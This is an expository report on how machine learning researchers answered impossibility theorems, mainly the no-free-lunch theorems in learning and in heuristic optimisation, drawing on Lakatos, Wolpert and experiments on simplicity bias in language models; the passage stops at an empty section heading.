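# How machine learning communities have responded to their own impossibility theorems

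## What an impossibility theorem says, and the ways a field can answer it

An impossibility theorem, which physicists call a no-go theorem, proves that no method of a given class can meet a given set of requirements in every situation of a given kind. Machine learning, in which programs learn rules from data, has produced a fair number of these theorems since the 1990s, and this report mainly covers four families. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does best on every problem. The disentanglement theorem rules out recovering the hidden factors behind a dataset from the raw data alone. The fairness theorems rule out a risk score that is fair by every common measure. The attribution theorems limit what anyone can conclude from feature scores, which are supposed to measure how much each input to a model contributed to its output.

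People disagree about how much such proofs are worth. *Are impossibility proofs possible* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, claims that very few negative results are meaningful and that even Alan Turing's should be treated with care. (A negative result is a finding, proved or experimental, that an approach cannot do or does not do what people hoped.) The post is probably too harsh, but many of these proofs are built in a way that makes them much narrower than the one-sentence summaries people repeat.

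### The parts of a theorem

Suppose a freight company runs many depots, each shipping glassware and books in equal numbers. In some depots every parcel of glassware weighs 1 kg and every parcel of books weighs 2 kg, and in the others the weights are reversed. A machine weighs each parcel and labels it "glass" or "books", following a rule that the company has fixed in advance for all depots. It is a theorem that no rule based on weight alone labels every parcel correctly in every depot. The proof is that whichever label a rule gives a 1 kg parcel, that label is wrong in the depots where the other kind of parcel is lighter.

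The theorem uses the words "no" and "every" to connect a requirement (every label correct), a class of methods (fixed rules that use only the weight), and a class of situations (depots of both types). If any of these parts changes, including the two connecting words, the conclusion no longer follows.

The company could accept a relaxation, which is a weaker version of the requirement. If it needs only half the labels to be right in every depot, it can print "glass" on everything. This gains little, because a rule's scores in the two types of depot always add up to 100 per cent, so no rule can reach even 51 per cent in both. The company could instead widen the class of methods by letting the machine look inside one parcel in each depot before it starts work. The machine then knows which kind is lighter and makes no mistakes. The situations could also be narrower than the theorem assumes. If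 the company in fact packs all its glass in the lighter boxes, depots of the other type do not exist, and the rule "1 kg means glass" is perfect. The proof needed both types of depot. A condition that a proof needs is called a premise, and the theorem doesn't apply where a premise fails.

"No rule is right in every depot" is easy to confuse with "in every depot, no rule is right". The second statement is false, because each depot has a rule that suits it perfectly. The proof shows only that each rule fails in some depot, and that different rules fail in different depots.

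Professionals make this mistake too. *Inverse Yogiisms* (Trefethen, 2016) collects true theorems that misled whole fields. The clearest example concerns polynomial interpolation, which approximates a function with a polynomial that passes through sample points on it. Georg Faber proved in 1914 that no system of sample points makes the polynomials converge to every continuous function as the number of points grows. Textbooks turned this into a warning against the technique. One from 1989 reads, "Polynomial interpolants rarely converge to a general continuous function." But if the sample points are Chebyshev points, which cluster towards the ends of the interval, a mild limit on how steep the function gets is more than enough to guarantee convergence. Almost any function that turns up in applications meets this condition, and the smoother the function, the faster the error shrinks. The software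 package Chebfun routinely uses polynomials with degrees in the thousands.

A mismatch over the class of situations can be harder to spot, because it may be in an appendix. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes a claimed proof that reaching artificial general intelligence through learning would take an infeasible amount of computation. The disputed work's abstract and introduction describe a distribution of situations and the behaviours that go with them, but the proof in its appendix requires that distribution to be arbitrary, as long as a computer can sample from it efficiently. The real world has one particular distribution, which may be far easier to learn from than the worst case.

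An impossibility theorem can depend on premises that nobody has listed. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides such results in physics into a goal, the physical assumptions, background assumptions that physicists hold on other grounds, the mathematical structure that represents them, and the framework, such as a particular theory, in which the proof takes place. People tend to overlook the mathematical structure. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time combine with the "internal" symmetries between kinds of particle only in a trivial way, side by side. They listed five conditions, but not the assumption that a structure called a Lie algebra represents the symmetries. Within a few years, three groups of physicists had arrived at supersymmetry, which combines the two sorts of symmetry by using a more general structure that mathematicians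 had introduced in the mid-1950s.

The historian of mathematics Lutzen points out that logic alone does not distinguish impossibility theorems from other theorems. The depot result can be restated as "every rule has a depot where it errs", which is the same theorem but does not sound like an impossibility. We call it an impossibility theorem because somebody wanted a rule that never errs. People want things for different reasons, so the same proof can matter to one person and not to another. Cuffaro argues that some theorems that are striking in debates on the foundations of quantum mechanics have no force when the aim is to build a classical system that reproduces quantum statistics.

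### The possible answers

Dardashti's main lesson is that a no-go theorem is a contradiction between several parts, and the proof does not settle which part to give up, so people have to decide that on other grounds. Most of the answers open to a field involve giving up one of the parts, and the rest are what people do when they keep all the parts.

- Deny that a premise holds. The company checks its depots and finds that the glass is always lighter. Anyone who restricts interpolation to reasonably smooth functions answers Faber this way, and the theorem remains true.

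- Relax a requirement. Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing whom the blog post *Impossibility proofs* quotes, suggests that people who cannot achieve something absolutely may settle for a solution that works with "sufficiently high probability". Lynch adds a useful side effect: the theorem may push developers to clarify what they claim for their systems. Sometimes the price of a relaxation is known exactly. Trefethen mentions max-cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Nobody has a fast method that always finds the best split, but a fast method exists for anyone willing to miss the best by 13 per cent.

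- Supply more information. One opened parcel per depot is enough. The proof itself often shows what to look for, because it works by exhibiting two situations that the method cannot tell apart, and whatever would tell them apart is the missing information.

- Change the question. Herbert Squire proved in 1933 that, in a fluid flowing between plates, no three-dimensional disturbance becomes unstable before some two-dimensional one does. Engineers therefore studied two dimensions. Trefethen explains why this pointed them to the wrong place: the theorem concerns what happens as time runs to infinity, and in a laboratory the fluid has left the apparatus long before. Over those short times three-dimensional disturbances can grow enough to set off turbulence. The better question was how much a disturbance can grow in the time available.

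- Withdraw the method, or give up the goal. Coleman and Mandula's theorem ended most work on combining the symmetries until supersymmetry arrived.

- Carry on unchanged. This may be ignorance or indifference. It may also be a sound judgement that the bad cases hardly ever come up, and from outside these look alike.

- Cite the theorem in support of something it does not show. The interpolation textbooks did this for decades. So did physicists who took a proof that John von Neumann published in 1932 as having settled that no deeper "hidden variables" lie beneath quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that the proof assumed what it set out to establish. In 1963 two physicists who did not know of the objection still called the proof decisive, and John Bell took it apart three years later.

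A field rarely gives only one answer. Different people may give different answers, and the same person may deny a premise in one application and relax a requirement in the next. Whether an answer is right depends on the circumstances. Carrying on unchanged is sensible if the conflict the theorem describes doesn't arise in practice, but doing so without checking is reckless.

### Lakatos on counterexamples

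The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew up an older list of this kind. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) stages a classroom argument over Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The class has a proof, but then a pupil brings in a cube with a cubical hollow inside it, for which the sum is 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which it is 0.

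One pupil surrenders and wants to scrap the formula. Another says the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and redefines "polyhedron" each time a new exception turns up. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. A third tries to be safe by claiming the formula only for convex solids, those without dents or holes. This is exception-barring, and the teacher objects that the pupil may have restricted the formula too much or too little, and has stopped looking at the proof. The teacher prefers lemma-incorporation, which means finding the exact step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and adding that step to the theorem as a condition. For example, a small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's face gives 3 because the face around it is a ring, and a line drawn across a ring does not cut it in two. The improved theorem covers only solids where any line drawn across a face cuts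 that face in two.

With impossibility theorems the roles are reversed. The hope is that some method works everywhere, and the proof itself supplies the counterexample, a depot or a data set on which the method fails. The same defences still apply. "That is not a realistic depot" is monster-barring if nobody can say what makes a depot realistic. "We only claim this for depots in the north" is exception-barring. Lemma-incorporation means reading the proof, seeing that it needs two depots with the weights swapped, and stating the condition under which a fixed rule does work, which is that the same kind of parcel must be lighter at every depot. Someone can then check whether that condition holds. People can therefore deny a premise lazily or carefully, and much of the argument over machine learning's theorems is about which of the two somebody has done.

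Lakatos's categories describe only some of the ways a field can respond, because they concern whether a claim is true. Surrender resembles withdrawing a method, but no category fits a public body that must choose between two measures of fairness, or a user who never hears of the proof.

In *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), the sociologist Bloor proposed that social structure decides which defence people choose. Small, closed groups under threat bar counterexamples as monsters, stable and separate institutions make room for exceptions, and open competition rewards those who rework the proof. If that is right, machine learning research, where people and ideas move about easily, ought to lean towards reworking proofs. The evidence is thin, because Bloor inferred individual mathematicians' social positions from the arguments they used in Lakatos's text, so those positions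 cannot also confirm the theory. Bloor also concedes that people in one setting may borrow arguments that belong to another.

### Research practice and deployed practice

Whether a field changed after a theorem should be judged separately for research practice and deployed practice. Research practice is what researchers propose, test and publish, and deployed practice is what companies, public bodies and software users do. The two can differ for a long time, since users may depend on a tool without reading the journals where its critics publish. Interpolation shows how slowly knowledge can spread even within a university subject. In 2016, with working software available, Trefethen still hoped that future textbooks would begin to tell students the method was reliable.

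Follow-up theorems are the most direct evidence of how an impossibility theorem affected research practice. After William McGlinn published an early, simple version of the symmetry theorem in 1964, several physicists weakened its assumptions within a year, so they must have read it closely. Coleman and Mandula's stronger version drew almost no such work, which made the question look settled. Supersymmetry showed that it was still open, so a lack of follow-up may only mean that people lost interest.

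Experiments can show a method succeeding where the theorem seemed to rule out success, which is good evidence that some premise of the theorem fails there. But they seldom show which premise, and the experimenters choose the test problems.

Counts of papers and citations can misrepresent how a field responded to a theorem. According to Dardashti, none of the three groups that found supersymmetry cited Coleman and Mandula in their original papers, because none of them was trying to get round the theorem; one group mentioned it later, in a footnote. A citation count would therefore have missed the most important response to the theorem. Counts are at least as likely to overstate a response, since an author can cite a theorem in the introduction and then proceed exactly as before. A published result can also go unnoticed. Lakatos's footnotes record that Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube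 and the picture frame in 1812–13, that Johann Hessel rediscovered the hollow cube in 1832, and that Louis Poinsot still did not know of the picture frame in 1858.

Even when activity clearly falls after a theorem, the theorem may not be the cause. *Theorems that impeded progress* (2019), a question posted online for mathematicians, says that the negative theorems in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) held back research on neural networks for more than a decade, but this is one witness's memory. Money and computing power also shape what people work on, and a graph of papers per year cannot separate their effects from the theorem's.

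Evidence about deployed practice is different, and all of it is indirect. Surveys record only what the people who reply say they do, and a question such as "do you check your model's explanations?" encourages flattering answers. Respondents who have never heard of a theorem cannot report a reaction to it, though it may have affected them through a changed software default. Download figures count installations, many of them automatic or made because another program needed the package, and do not show whether anyone relied on the output. Statutes and court rulings are firmer evidence because they have a date and a text. But they record what an authority requires, which may differ from what happens, and legislators may have acted for reasons unrelated to the theorem. A conclusion is safest where two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses agree, and where the people who changed course gave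 the theorem as their reason.

No published study seems to compare how machine learning communities reacted to several of their own impossibility theorems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys many such results but sorts them by the mechanism behind the impossibility rather than by how people responded, and Dardashti's comparison covers only physics. Any comparison across machine learning therefore has to draw on separate case histories that different people compiled for different purposes. The evidence that a field changed may be citations in one history and a court ruling in another.

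## "The premises do not describe our world": no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with their correct labels and then labels new ones. In the mid-1990s two researchers proved that, under a particular way of scoring performance, every method of doing this is exactly as good as every other. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, showed that good performance in some learning situations is offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem: loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, each does better than the other on equally many possible truths. (A related theorem covers search and optimisation.) The usual response is that the theorem is correct but harmless, because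 it averages over possible worlds that are mostly nothing like ours.

### Counting the errors

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways the world could be. A learner tastes six of the eight kinds and has to predict the other two.

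Whatever the six bowls tasted like, four possibilities remain for the last two. The learner must predict one of these four, and the table gives the number of errors in each case.

| Prediction | Truth: both tasty | Truth: only the first | Truth: only the second | Truth: neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
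| Neither | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row averages one error in two predictions, the same as random guessing. More generally, for any finite set of inputs and any training set that leaves some of them out, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen inputs wrong when averaged over all possible labellings. With k possible labels instead of two, the share is (k − 1)/k.

The proof needs two premises. The first is that we count only errors on unseen inputs, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error. If the six tasted bowls counted too, a learner that remembered them would beat one that forgot them. The second is that the average is uniform, so all four columns of the table get the same weight.

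The theorem also covers procedures for choosing between learning methods. Researchers usually choose by cross-validation, in which they hide part of the training data, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the hidden part. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a second scientist who does the same but keeps the candidate with the most mistakes. Once the list of candidates is fixed, each scientist's procedure is a rule that turns training data into predictions, and the theorem applies to every such rule. Suppose the candidates are "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty", and all six tasted bowls were bad. Cross-validation predicts that the last two are also bad (the bottom row of the table), while the opposite procedure predicts that both are tasty (the top row), and both rows average one error.

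Another version of the theorem does not use the uniform average. In a standard textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014) prove that for every learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, although another learner makes no errors on that task. This result has the same form as the depot theorem.

### Why people dismiss it

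Rao, Gordon and Spears responded quickly to Schaffer's law in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995). They accepted the law as true but argued that it matters only in a uniformly random universe.

Giving every labelling the same weight is a very strong assumption, even though it seems natural when you have no idea which one is true. It makes each unseen label a fresh coin toss, whatever the labels seen so far. After a million 1s in a row, the next symbol is as likely to be 0 as 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that on this assumption a thousand years of blue skies give no reason to expect a blue one tomorrow. A learner therefore cannot use past labels to predict unseen ones, which is why no learner beats guessing under the uniform average.

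The reply to the textbook version is slightly different, because that version doesn't average over anything. Every learner fails on some task, but this does no harm if that task never comes up.

I think this answer succeeds against the claim that all learning methods are equally good in practice. — 

Wolpert disowned that claim in the 1996 paper itself, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note. But saying that the world is not uniform isn't enough to justify preferring one learner to another. Suppose the six bowls the learner tastes are nearly always bad, while the other two remain toss-ups. That distribution is far from uniform, yet the table does not change. Rao and colleagues found that performance still cancels out whenever the distribution has certain symmetries. They saw no reason to expect such symmetries in our universe, but anyone who wants to recommend a particular learner still has to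 say what structure our universe does have.

Lattimore and Hutter propose favouring simplicity, which they measure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A very short program can print a million 1s, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about a million bits long. Their prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data) comes from Ray Solomonoff. It gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simple labellings get far more weight than random ones.

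They prove that, under this prior, some learner does better than random guessing when the set of inputs is large enough and the training set covers all but a fixed number of them. The labelling "1 for everything" has a short program, so its probability stays above a fixed value however many inputs there are. Labellings that give 1 throughout the training data and then break the pattern become negligibly probable as the number of inputs grows. A learner that has seen only 1s can therefore beat random guessing by predicting 1 again, and in all other cases it can at least match random guessing on average. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only that the error is somewhere below one half. Also, no computer can calculate the prior exactly.

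Wolpert replies that they have assumed a prior and then shown that it favours some learners, which the theorem allows. He is right, and the question becomes whether the prior suits real problems. *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance* similarly argues that preferring simple explanations can be useful only on some subset of all possible tasks. Somebody still has to show that real tasks belong to that subset.

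### Measuring how simple real data is

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to show this by experiment. They first compressed Amazon reviews and recorded speech with the ordinary compression program bzip2. Including the program needed to unpack them, the compressed reviews took up 393.2 MB and the speech 8.36 GB. When the researchers randomly shuffled the data before compressing it, the sizes rose to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB. Uniformly random data would practically never compress as far as the original data did. However, these data are inputs, and the theorem averages over labels, so a second experiment matters more.

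In that experiment a trained classifier served as the compression program. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability p, someone who has the classifier can store that label in about −log₂ p bits, which is almost nothing when the classifier is confident and right. The team added these bits to the size of the compressed network and about 2.5 KB of code, then compared the total with the number of bits needed to store the labels directly. Random labels can almost never be compressed, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Yet the labels of most of the tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet) shrank well below their direct size, as did those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

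Goldblum and colleagues also proved a no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are uniformly random, then with high probability no classifier does appreciably better than guessing unless its description is long compared with the dataset. Their response is much better than just saying that our world is different, because they identified the property of random labels that makes learning impossible, restated the theorem in terms of it, and checked whether real labels have it. This is close to what Lakatos called lemma-incorporation.

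One weakness of this evidence is that the datasets came from public collections, and researchers probably don't keep many datasets on which nothing works. The paper concedes that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like, and that its findings may not hold for all of them.

### Do the models prefer simple answers?

Simple data helps only a learner that prefers simple answers. This preference is an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some explanations of the data over others that fit equally well. Goldblum and colleagues looked for a bias towards simplicity in several kinds of neural network.

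Convolutional networks are designed for images and exploit the tendency of neighbouring pixels to belong together. The team turned tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. A small convolutional network still learned to predict the labels well. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its performance, which suggests that the network succeeded because of a general preference for simplicity.

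The test for language models used number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, where i is the position in the sequence counting from 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than a much smaller version did.

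GPT-3 had been trained on a huge amount of text, so its preference for simplicity might come from that training. The team therefore tested untrained versions of the earlier GPT-2, with random parameters. On sequences of ten symbols, these models produced repetitive patterns far more often than chance would. On sequences of 100 symbols, the effect nearly disappeared. Uniformly random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36, and the three sizes of untrained GPT-2 scored between 97.99 and 98.00. The trained versions scored between 46.34 and 60.81, with the largest model lowest. With 100,000 sequences per model, the gap between the untrained models and chance is statistically reliable but tiny, so nearly all of the preference for simplicity on this test came from training.

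The last experiment examined the common advice to use small models for small datasets and large models for large ones. GoogLeNet, a small network, scored 93.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 69.8 per cent on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A larger network, ViT-B/16, scored 72.0 and 81.1 per cent. The team blended the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, and got 93.9 and 81.1 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the blend scored 72.0 per cent, three points below GoogLeNet alone. It also had to learn its mixing weight from each dataset, so the experiment supports a general method more than a single all-purpose model.

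### What the two sides disagree about

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, describes the theorems as a tool for comparing learners and calls it a category error to read their uniform distribution as a description of the world. How well a learner does depends on how closely it matches the distribution of problems it meets, so saying only that this distribution isn't uniform doesn't help anyone choose a learner. On this view, the theorems are valuable because they lead people to state weak, reasonable assumptions that are still strong enough to beat guessing.

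Wolpert's second theorem averages over all possible distributions of problems instead of over the problems themselves, and again finds that all learners perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the difficulty up a level. They seem to be right, because a uniform average over all distributions gives each labelling the same average weight, which amounts to the original uniform average. They also quote Wolpert arguing in 1996 that the burden of proof lies with anyone who uses a particular learner. They reply that anyone who says "all algorithms are equivalent, on average" has to justify the average.

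They propose distinguishing two kinds of learner. A data-only learner takes in data and returns predictions, and the theorem shows that any such learner has a bias that fails in some situations. A model-dependent learner also takes in a model, such as a list of candidate rules, which the user chooses for the problem. The standard method of picking the rule with the fewest training errors is model-dependent. If there are N candidate rules and n independent training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln N / 2n), whatever the truth is. This bound justifies the method relative to the list. Picking the rule with the most training errors has no such justification, because it leads towards the worst rule on the list. The user still has to argue separately that the list contains a good rule.

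Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In a simplified form with ten candidates and 10,000 examples, its expected error is at most about 1.5 percentage points worse than the best candidate's. This seems to contradict the theorem that cross-validation only ties with its opposite.

Suppose there are a million kinds of bowl, a random sample of a thousand, and the same two candidates as before, "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty". If 90 per cent of all bowls are tasty, cross-validation picks the first candidate and is wrong about roughly 10 per cent of the remaining bowls, while the opposite procedure is wrong about roughly 90 per cent. If exactly half of all bowls are tasty and the sample happens to contain a few more tasty bowls than bad ones, the remainder must contain a few more bad ones, so cross-validation picks the wrong candidate and does slightly worse than the opposite procedure.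 Labellings that split almost evenly vastly outnumber lopsided ones, and cross-validation's many tiny losses on them cancel out its rare enormous wins. The two procedures therefore tie on average over all labellings, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. Wolpert speculates that such head-to-head differences might one day provide a rationale for cross-validation.

Nobody in this dispute rejects the proof, but the two sides disagree partly about its use. Goldblum and colleagues think no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias, while Wolpert thinks they are the reason to have those discussions. Yet the 2024 experiments come close to what Wolpert asked for, since they test an explicit assumption, that real labels are compressible.

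The critics also disagree more substantially among themselves. Lattimore and Hutter, like Goldblum and colleagues, look for one broad bias that suits nearly all real problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it "highly implausible" that machine learning relies on any general assumption about how learnable the world is. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused David Hume of a mistake in reasoning about induction. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. This disagreement is partly empirical, so experiments across many domains can bear on it.

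### What changed

Researchers kept using cross-validation as before. Wolpert, the theorem's author, finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the opposite of cross-validation. He also adapted the method for search algorithms, where it worked well in tests, though he adds that these results provide no formal justification. He explains clearly why using cross-validation is compatible with the theorem, even though the theorem does not justify it.

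Researchers did respond in some ways. Much of the early follow-up work looked for other distributions under which all learners tie. Some applied researchers took the theorem as a reason to ask where each method works best. In *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, for example, Harris starts from Schaffer's law, regrets that it doesn't describe when a given learner has the advantage, and then studies the biases of two ways of building decision trees.

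Teachers seem to have kept the theorem mainly as a lesson that learners need a bias. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook presents the version in which every learner fails on some task, and leaves out the claim that all learners are equal on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the lesson to work by Tom Mitchell in 1980, well before Schaffer and Wolpert, so the theorem probably gave teachers a proof of something they already believed.

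The largest change in the field went against the advice people had drawn from the theorem. Goldblum and colleagues (2024) cite papers from 1999 to 2013 that used no-free-lunch results to argue for methods tailored to each problem. During and after that period, researchers replaced hand-designed image features and special-purpose language models with neural networks, and then increasingly used one design, the transformer, for text, images and tables. Goldblum and colleagues offer a justification for this trend after most of it had happened. They do not show that anyone switched because they had found a flaw in the no-free-lunch argument, and better results are a simpler explanation. Transformers also have limits. They do a bounded amount of computation on each input and fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure, so they will not necessarily learn a task that a short program can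 solve.

Large pre-trained models also make it harder to say where a learner's bias comes from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account works best when the user gives the method an explicit model, and they admit that deep learning blurs the separation between model and method. GPT-2's architecture was the same before and after training, but the average complexity of its output fell from 98 to as low as 46, which suggests that the training text supplied most of the bias. A pre-trained model may therefore do well on a new task as much because of information from earlier data as because the world happens to suit its design.

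## "The theorem permits more methods": no-free-lunch theorems in heuristic optimisation

Optimisation, the search for the best option among many, has a no-free-lunch theorem similar to the one for supervised learning, but people have used it very differently. Many researchers cite it as a reason to invent another algorithm.

A van that tours 20 towns and returns to the first has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, far too many to check one by one. Faster exact methods exist, but they can also take too long on large problems, so people often use a heuristic, a quick method that tends to find a good solution but doesn't guarantee the best one. A metaheuristic is a general recipe for building heuristics for different kinds of problems. Oskay's *When Optimization Meets Clickbait* describes two classic ones. Tabu search keeps a list of recently visited solutions and avoids them for a while. Simulated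 annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution so that it can escape a route that no small change would improve, and it does this less often as the run goes on.

These methods need only an objective function, which scores every candidate solution, for example by the length of a route. They treat the function as a black box, so their only information about it is the scores of the candidates they have tried.

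### What the theorem says

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all black-box searches perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions. For any two search methods a and b, and any number of steps m,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where d is a list of m scores and each sum runs over every objective function f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both methods. One of them can be random search. One can even be a method that always moves to the worst neighbouring solution.

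The proof assumes a finite number of candidates and possible scores. It also counts only distinct candidates, because a method that keeps retrying old ones wastes steps and can do worse than random search. Methods tie for the same reason as in supervised learning, which is that under a uniform average, past scores can't be used to predict the scores of untried candidates.

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found exactly which sets of equally likely functions produce this tie. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, explain their result, known as the sharpened theorem. All methods tie on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set.

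Suppose one of four boxes holds a prize. Shuffling the contents turns one of the four possible arrangements into another, so the set of arrangements is closed under permutation, and a searcher opens 2.5 boxes on average to find the prize, whatever the order. If the prize is never in the fourth box, the set is no longer closed. A searcher who leaves that box until last then opens two boxes on average, and one who starts with it opens three.

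### Do real problems meet the condition?

Closed sets are rare. With four candidates and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions are closed, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the number of candidates grows. But *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) points out that this count proves little about real problems, because nobody draws them at random from all possible sets.

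Igel and Toussaint give a better argument. In many real problems, similar candidates have fairly similar scores, so the best candidate is never next to the worst. Shuffling the scores can put them side by side, which produces a function outside the set. Any set of problems that limits how much the scores of neighbouring candidates can differ in this way therefore fails the condition.

In McDermott's example, the best tour of six towns has length 6 and the worst has length 32. Swapping two adjacent towns in the best tour gives six similar tours, each of length 8. If the lengths of the best and worst tours are exchanged, the formerly best tour has length 32, while the six similar tours still have length 8. No map could produce these lengths. Between them, the six similar tours use each road of the original tour four times, so their lengths must total at least 4 × 32 = 128, but they total 48.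 The set of all six-town tour problems is therefore not closed, and the theorem does not rule out one method beating another on it.

Assuming only that the function is simple is a less reliable way around the no-free-lunch theorem in optimisation than in supervised learning. If a sensible search does well on a function, swapping that function's best and worst scores produces a new one that takes hardly any longer to describe but leads the search to the wrong place. Stefan Droste and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind, the "almost no free lunch" theorem. Such functions look contrived, though, and there is little reason to expect many of them in practice.

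As Wolpert did for learning, Wolpert and Macready argue that structure in real problems justifies a choice of algorithm only if the user knows that structure and builds it in. McDermott answers that an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. Standard methods try small variations on good solutions, which suits any problem where similar solutions score similarly, and decades of trial and error have eliminated methods that did badly. These positions are compatible because Wolpert and Macready ask what would justify a choice in advance, while McDermott asks what works.

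### From "no best method" to "one more method"

*Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) collects passages in which inventors of such algorithms give the theorem as their motive. The 2014 paper on the grey wolf optimizer, which supposedly imitates a hunting pack, says the theorem "motivates our attempts to develop a new meta-heuristic". The 2015 antlion paper lists several established methods and then says the theorem "allows researchers to propose new algorithms". A 2021 paper inspired by Ali Baba and the forty thieves argues similarly and concludes that "the door is still open".

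The idea behind this is sensible. If no method is best on every problem, a field that relies on one method will do badly on some problems, and a new method might do well on those. Someone with several different methods can also try them all. And the antlion paper is literally right that the theorem permits more methods, because it doesn't rule out proposing new ones.

But the theorem applies to the new method too. Averaged over all functions, the grey wolf optimizer only ties with random search, so the same argument would equally support publishing random search. If the inventors care only about realistic problems, the set of those problems is probably not closed under permutation, and the theorem then doesn't rule out that some existing method is already the best on all of them. (McDermott thinks this is unlikely, but because of experiments, not the theorem.) Either way, a new method needs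 some other justification, such as evidence that it exploits a kind of structure that existing methods miss.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also object that the theorem fails for continuous problems, the kind that the grey wolf and antlion algorithms are applied to. This objection is weaker, because mathematicians disagree about whether a version of the theorem holds for these problems, and a digital computer works with a finite set of numbers anyway.

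Wolpert and Macready concluded that good results on a few sample problems are a poor guide to performance on others, which is awkward for most of these papers. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, go further and suggest that many papers would never appear if authors had to explain how they got round the theorem. McDermott suspects that some authors mention the theorem defensively, in case a reviewer brings it up.

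### How common the misuse is

Reviewers gathered 111 papers from 2022 whose algorithms carried labels such as "new", "novel", "enhanced" or "improved", or about two a week. About 65 per cent proposed improved versions of existing algorithms, 19 per cent introduced a new metaphor, and 16 per cent combined two algorithms.

The reviewers found that 57 per cent of the papers did not mention the no-free-lunch theorem. In their judgement, the other 43 per cent either described it incompletely or misused it to support developing new algorithms. That figure combines a minor fault with a serious one, so the share of papers that misused the theorem could be much smaller. The sample was also just the papers the reviewers happened to find, so it is a weak basis for claims about the whole field.

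The reviewers seem to apply the theorem too broadly themselves. At least seven improved versions of the whale optimization algorithm appeared in 2022, and several of their inventors complained that the original gets stuck on mediocre solutions, although its own inventors had reported very competitive results. The reviewers attribute this mismatch to the theorem, but the theorem concerns averages over all functions, or over sets of functions closed under permutation, so it doesn't explain results on a few dozen test problems. A more ordinary explanation is that many standard test problems have their best solution in the middle of the search space, which gives an advantage to any algorithm that tends to look there.

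Their evidence on progress is more useful. They compared recent results on five engineering design problems with results from about 20 years earlier. The largest improvement was 3.2 per cent, for the weight of a spring. On a welded beam, the solution from 2000 was 0.5 per cent better than the recent average. They left out results they could not reproduce. One paper had reported a cost of 5,885 for a pressure vessel, but the reviewers got 302,448 when they put the paper's solution into the cost formula.

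### Old methods under new names

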